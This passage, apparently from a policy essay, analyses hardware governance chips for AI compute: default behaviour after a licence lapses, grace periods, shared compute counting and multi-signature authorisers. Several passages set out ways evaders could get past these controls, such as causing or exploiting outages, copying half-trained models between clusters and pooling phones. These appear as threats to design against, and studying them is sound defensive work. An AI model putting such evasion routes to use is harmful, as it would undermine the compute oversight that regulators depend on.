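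Tamper sensors are riskier because the damage may be permanent. Mike Dow of the chipmaker Silicon Labs told Semiconductor Engineering that sensors on a device's case can be sensitive enough to cause trouble during manufacturing. Extreme cold or a fall must not set them off. Designers can filter out isolated signals and try a warning or a restart before permanently disabling the chip, but the delay also gives a real intruder more time.

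These physical attacks usually require access to each machine, so they are a poor way to stop millions of devices. An attacker who can reach a hospital computer could also break it whether or not it fails closed. Destroying an authoriser's keys could stop millions of devices, so the keys need far more protection than any single chip.

### Safeguards against secret or targeted refusal

For licences that apply to individual devices, Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a signature from any one of several major states, so that a device would stop only if all of them refused to sign. This would prevent a single hostile government from shutting down a hospital's computers, but it would also let a smuggler keep devices running with the help of one friendly government.

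If chips run only after a trusted server confirms their location, the server's operator can also stop particular chips by ignoring their messages. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests making the messages anonymous and letting chips use servers run by several states. Even then, an operator might refuse to answer any device that did not identify itself.

Davidad demands that authorities disclose any policy that can stop a computation, although he would let the policies include some confidential material, such as data for security tests. Disclosure would rule out a secret kill command, but it might not rule out an unfair refusal. If the published policy says that chips stop without a licence, an authoriser can stop anyone's chips without breaking the policy by not replying to their request. To prevent this, the policy would also have to list the permitted reasons for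 refusal and set a deadline for a decision. A court or a second authoriser would have to enforce the deadline, because the chip could not tell whether the authoriser had failed to reply or the chip's owner had thrown the reply away.

An outside body would also need to know whether the authoriser had treated similar applicants alike, including those it refused. *Technical Options* suggests that proving the authoriser did not sign something would probably require evidence from every device that holds its private key. Each backup kept in case the key is destroyed therefore adds another device to check.

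Davidad's idea is to allow updates that permanently restrict later ones. Such updates could forbid abusive rules, but the written flexHEG proposal, which he co-wrote, says the idea is probably infeasible in early versions. Engineers would have to define terms such as "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to detect one, in firmware that nobody could later correct. The people who set the rules might also choose not to limit their own power.

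A state could also write protections into its laws or constitution. These would help its citizens if its courts were independent, but would do little for a foreign owner whose chips depended on that state's signature.

The simplest safeguard Aarne and Petrie recommend is to put enforcement only on specialised AI chips, not on personal communication devices. Putting a governance chip in every computing device would remove that protection. A government could then shut down an opposition party's computers a week before an election by letting their licences lapse, and blame a faulty server.

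## Working out the default for different kinds of device

Some parts of the dispute are questions of arithmetic, although nobody can calculate whether a government would abuse its power over licences. Chip speeds are public, and engineers who build industrial shutdown systems have methods for weighing needless halts against missed emergencies. Estimates of the harm from a halt or an evasion are mostly guesswork, so every probability and dollar figure below is illustrative unless a source is given.

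### The break-even rule

The inequality in the case for halting charged the cost of a halt to every device that failed its check. Stopping an evader is the purpose of the chip, so a better version counts only the losses of honest owners. Let *q* again be the probability that an unverified device belongs to an evader. Let *R* be the expected harm if an evader's device keeps running, which combines the chance of a catastrophe with its size, and let *H* be the harm if an honest owner's device halts. Halting does less harm on average when

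*q* × *R* > (1 − *q*) × *H*.

If honest faults are ten times as common as evasion, *q* is 1/11 and *R* must be more than 10 times *H*. If they are a thousand times as common, *R* must be more than 1,000 times *H*.

In the smuggling example, 3,000 smuggled chips and 97 licensed ones fail their checks in an ordinary week, so halting is worthwhile if *R* is more than about 3% of *H*. In a mass outage, 97,000 licensed chips fail along with the 3,000 smuggled ones, and halting is worthwhile only if *R* is more than 32 times *H*. The threshold is a thousand times higher, although the chips and their owners are the same.

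*H* is easy to underestimate. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, warns that operators lose trust in a safety system that often shuts a plant down for no reason, and may bypass it temporarily or for good. Each restart also gives people a chance to make mistakes. Wrongful halts could likewise lead honest chip owners to evade the controls. A company that had twice lost the use of its computers to a licensing fault might look for unlocked chips.

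### When a million devices fail together

Suppose a million devices each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an honest fault in any week. About 1,000 will fail each week, and the number will almost always be between 900 and 1,100. If all million fail within an hour, a fault at the authoriser would easily explain it. Independent faults could not, and evasion could do so only if a million owners all decided to cheat at the same moment. Even if 1,000 of the owners are evaders, *q* is only 0.1%, so *R* would have to be 999 times *H* before halting made sense.

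An authority that can see many devices can distinguish the two situations, but a single chip cannot, so its designers have to choose one response for both.

The natural choice is to average over the chip's life. Suppose the smuggling example runs for ten years, with one outage long enough to affect every chip. If we count each chip once a week, ordinary weeks produce about 1.56 million failures among smuggled chips and 50,000 among licensed ones, and the outage adds another 97,000 among licensed ones. Over the decade, *q* is still about 91%, which favours halting if *R* is more than about a tenth of *H*.

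But this assumes that a halt during the outage does no more harm than any other. If each halt during the outage did 100 times as much harm, because no working machine was available to borrow, *R* would have to be more than about six times the harm of an ordinary halt. The harm from one bad week in ten years can therefore exceed the harm from all the other weeks combined.

An authority could recognise an outage and let all chips keep running, but evaders could then go unnoticed among the legitimate users. An evader who waited for an outage to happen would gain little if outages totalled three days a decade. They would gain more by causing one, or by staying offline after one ended and blaming slow repairs. An authority could reduce this problem by requiring evidence of what each chip computed during the outage before issuing that chip's next licence.

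### How much computing fits into a grace period

NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 1,979 trillion operations a second in BF16, a number format common in AI training. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a specification page, explains that the figure relies on "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some calculations, and that the rate halves without it. Chips also spend part of training waiting for data. If we assume that a cluster achieves 40% of the rate without sparsity, each chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second.

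At that speed, 10,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in a day and 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 90 days. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, European law presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The table gives the number of operations possible in each grace period as a share of that threshold.

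| Grace period | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 35% |
| 3 days | 10% | 104% |
| 11 days | 38% | 380% |
| 90 days | 311% | 3,110% |

A cluster of 10,000 chips could have a grace period of just over 11 days, long enough to outlast all five certificate and signature failures described earlier, and still do less than half the computing needed to reach the European threshold. A cluster of 100,000 chips would pass the threshold in just under three days.

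The threshold is a convenient yardstick, but nobody has shown that models become dangerous at exactly that size. It triggers legal duties for developers, and the European Commission must amend it as needed to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. A grace period fixed in a chip's circuitry could not change with it. An evader may also have done most of the training before the licence lapsed. If a forbidden run had already reached 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, three more days on 10,000 chips would finish it.

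The risk depends on the amount of computing, so it would make more sense to set the allowance in operations. An allowance of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the European threshold, would last 100,000 chips about seven hours, 10,000 chips about three days and 1,000 chips about four weeks. A single H100 would take 79 years to use it up.

### Keeping count across a cluster

An allowance in operations is harder to enforce than one in days. If each chip counted only its own work, the owner of 100,000 chips would get 100,000 separate allowances. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a way to keep a shared count, using a guarantee processor that controls each chip's network connection:

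1. Each chip powers off and on again, which clears any earlier work from its memory.
2. Its guarantee processor picks a new session number and sets the count for that session to zero. The count rises as the chip works.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches its list of all the sessions it knows about and their counts.
4. The receiving guarantee processor adds any new sessions to its own list. If it already has a session, it keeps the higher count.

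The list adds up to the amount of computing that could have contributed to the data on that chip. Separate entries prevent double counting. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to another, which performs 1,000 and sends it back, a single running total could reach 5,000 instead of 3,000. The list for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that such chips normally exchange.

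An owner with ten clusters could still use up the allowance on one, copy out the half-trained model and load it into the next as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, the proposal suggests requiring either an auditor's approval or a long delay before outside data can be used. With an allowance of 10<sup>24</sup> operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10<sup>25</sup> would take ten allowances and nine delays, or more than two years. Small amounts of data could enter freely, as long as the guarantee processors tracked the total.

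The method works only if each guarantee processor can reliably measure its own chip's work. It also does not stop an evader who only wants to run a finished model.

### Several authorisers

Adding authorisers makes it less likely that all of them will be unavailable, but it also gives thieves more keys to steal. Industrial safety engineers face a similar trade-off. Ye gives the example of a pipeline with two emergency valves, one after the other. Either valve can stop the flow, so an emergency becomes dangerous only if both fail to close. However, the second valve also makes it more likely that one will close by accident and halt the pipeline unnecessarily.

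According to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, if *k* out of *n* devices have to act to shut a system down, then *n* − *k* + 1 of them have to behave properly to avoid a needless shutdown. Making it easier to stop the system in an emergency therefore makes accidental stops more likely.

A governance chip needs signatures as permission to run. If it requires *k* signatures from *n* authorisers, a thief must obtain *k* keys to forge a licence, and honest owners cannot get one if *n* − *k* + 1 authorisers are unavailable. With five authorisers and three required signatures, both numbers are three.

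Suppose that each of five authorisers has a 1% chance of being unavailable when a chip needs it and a 1% chance that a thief has its key. If these failures are independent, the probability that at least three authorisers are unavailable is

10 × 0.01<sup>3</sup> × 0.99<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.01<sup>4</sup> × 0.99 + 0.01<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.00001.

There are ten ways to choose three authorisers out of five and five ways to choose four. The same sum gives the chance that a thief has at least three keys. The other possibilities follow in the same way:

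| Signatures needed | Honest owners cannot get a licence | A thief can forge a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20 |
| 2 of 5 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 billion |

We can work out how many signatures to require by multiplying the probability of each failure by the harm it would cause. Three is best if neither a forged licence nor a missing one would do more than about 100 times as much harm as the other. Four is best if a forged licence would do between 100 and a million times as much harm as a missing one. Requiring all five makes sense only if a forged licence would do more than about a million times as much harm. Governments that agree to a treaty giving each of them a veto are implicitly making that judgement, unless they want the veto for other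 reasons.

### Failures that authorisers share

These odds are too optimistic, because authorisers can fail together. Reliability engineers often allow for this with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with the other components. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, K. N. Fleming introduced the method in 1975, and it may be the most widely used across industries. The method assumes that a shared cause disables every component at once.

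Suppose that a tenth of each authoriser's 1% unavailability comes from a shared cause. All five are then unavailable together 0.1% of the time, and each is separately unavailable 0.9% of the time. If chips need three of the five signatures, the separate failures block licences about 0.0007% of the time. The total chance that honest owners cannot get a licence is therefore about 1 in 1,000, and the shared cause accounts for more than 99% of it. If all the failures were independent, the chance would be about 1 in 100,000.

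Changing the number of signatures required hardly helps. If one signature were enough, the chance of having no licence would still be about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 billion without the shared cause. Adding authorisers would not help either if they all had the same weakness. The same is true of theft. If there were a 0.1% chance that a flaw in a common brand of signing device had exposed all five keys, the chance that a thief could forge licences would be at least 0.1%, even if every authoriser had to sign.

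A beta factor of 10% is high by the checklist in IEC 61508, the safety standard, which gives 1% to 10% for sensors and valves and 0.5% to 5% for the computers that control them. But Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, found higher values in practice. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with the staff.

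For each type of equipment, the study counted the dangerous hidden failures and how many of them belonged to a common-cause event. Among shutdown valves, 68 of 279 such failures were part of one. The study's suggested beta factors range from 11% to 20%, compared with 5% to 7% in a 2013 industry handbook. Results varied greatly between installations, and valves are a poor model for signing servers, but the findings are still evidence that engineers can overestimate how independent their equipment is.

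In the example with three signatures, the beta factor would have to fall to about 0.1% before shared failures became as rare as separate ones. That is roughly the best possible score on Humphreys's 1987 checklist. The worst is 30%, a figure *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) also gives in its study of digital controls for nuclear plants. The checklist weights operating procedures more heavily than any other item. That seems right for authorisers too, because forgotten expiry dates have often caused trouble.

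Rausand and Lundteigen recommend physical separation and different hardware and software. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014) cautions that diversity reduces common-cause failures but never eliminates them. If five governments used the same signing program and a certificate inside it expired, all five would fail as authorisers at the same time.

A grace period can cover some of the failures that extra authorisers cannot. Unavailability of 0.1% is just under nine hours a year. With a three-day grace period, chips would keep running if this came as one nine-hour outage each year, but if it came as a single outage of about 88 hours every ten years, they would halt for the last 16 hours. A grace period cannot help if somebody permanently destroys all the keys, and it does not protect against theft.

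### Three kinds of device

The table applies these calculations to a 10,000-chip training cluster, a computer service that a hospital depends on, and a phone. The first three rows use invented inputs.

| | Training cluster | Hospital service | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest faults for each evasion | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| *H*, harm from a wrongful halt | $1.5 million | $10 million | $50 |
| *R* needed to justify halting | $15 million | $10 billion | $500,000 |
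| Grace period | hours or days, depending on size | none needed for approved software | none needed |
| Signatures needed | three or four of five | one of five for approved software | none to keep running |
| Default after a lapse | halt when the grace period ends | restricted mode | keep running |

**Training clusters.** The $1.5 million is the cost of three idle days at $500,000 a day. Suppose an evader with a training cluster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. *R* is then $100 million, and the chips should halt. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, *R* is $1 million and the chips should keep running. The break-even chance is about 1 in 7,000.

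A grace period would improve these odds by giving honest owners time to fix their faults. If nine out of ten honest faults ended within three days, there would be one honest owner for each evader among those whose chips were still unverified. *R* would then need to be only $1.5 million to justify a halt. However, each evader could run up to 10<sup>24</sup> operations during the grace period. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for 10,000 chips but not for 100,000.

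**Essential services.** The $10 million is a crude price for one death. *R* would have to be $10 billion to justify a halt, which is implausible for a scan-reading program that an authority has already approved. But 10,000 chips in a hospital company's data centre could reach the European threshold in 29 days if they could be used to train a model. The exemption should therefore apply only to the approved programs, because if it covered everything the company ran, evaders would set up hospital companies.

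Authorities that did not want their approval to be permanent could renew it with a single signature. *Technical Options* suggests that different types of update could need different numbers of signatures, and licences could work the same way. A thief with one key could keep a program running after its approval should have ended, but could not use that key to train a new model.

**Personal and embedded devices.** The case for letting a phone keep running is that it is too slow to train a large model alone. Even a single H100 would need almost 800 years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a phone is much slower. A better objection is that someone could combine many phones. Ten million phones, each managing a trillion useful operations a second, would be more than twice as fast as the 10,000-chip cluster and could reach the European threshold in 12 days. But slow connections would probably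 keep them from training one large model, and an evader would have to control all of them without anybody noticing. The case for letting a medical pump keep running is stronger still, because a wrongful halt could kill a patient.

These answers apply to lapsed licences, not to firmware that has failed a signature check.

### When the harm could be civilisation-wide

The dollar figures matter much less if one of the harms could end civilisation. If a training cluster might produce an AI system that nobody could control, halting is better even when *q* is tiny, as in the argument from irreversibility. If a shared failure would stop every phone, pump and power station, *H* is enormous, and the devices should keep running if *R* is modest.

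If every device carried a governance chip, both harms could be that large. The value of civilisation would then cancel out of the comparison, leaving only two probabilities. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of a failure long enough to halt every device, and that society would never recover from 1 in 1,000 such halts. A closed default would then create a 1 in 100,000 annual risk of permanent collapse. It would be worth having only if it reduced the annual risk of an equally permanent AI catastrophe by more than that. If society would never recover from 1 in 10 halts, the reduction would have to be more than 1 in 1,000.

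A restricted mode that limited only large clusters would avoid most of this trade-off, because most of the danger of collapse presumably comes from halting everything else.

### Where the arithmetic stops helping

Expected values become unreliable when a tiny probability multiplies an enormous loss. If human extinction is counted as a loss of a billion billion dollars, and a phone that keeps running has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing it, *R* is $1 million, twice what the table requires for halting the phone. But nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion chance from zero. Someone could just as easily claim a one-in-a-trillion chance that halting the phone would lead to the end of civilisation, and the calculation would then favour leaving it on.

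A very small calculated risk can also be smaller than the chance that the calculation is wrong. The 1 in 100,000 figure for three signatures assumes that the authorisers fail independently. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they secretly depend on the same supplier, and that they would then all be unavailable at once 1% of the time. That possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, ten times the calculated figure.

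Data on individual components would not be enough to choose a default. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) observes that engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails overall but very little about how often several fail together.

Even a correct beta factor would not show how many devices fail at once. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, test repair policies on 31 failure models with the same beta factor for any pair of components. In a large system, such models can differ widely in how many components fail at once. The same number of failures can also have very different effects, depending on which components fail. A thousand computers failing in one country's power stations could cause a blackout, whereas the same number of phones failing in different cities would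 be a nuisance.

Comparisons are most reliable when one of the harms has a limit. One phone can do only a limited amount of computing, so its owner should not lose the use of it because of speculation about *R*. A training cluster that regularly saves its work loses mainly time and money when it halts, so its designers can accept a fairly high rate of false alarms. Neither harm has a clear limit in a data centre that runs hospital software beside large training jobs, and its operators would do well to put the two on separate chips before a licence lapses.
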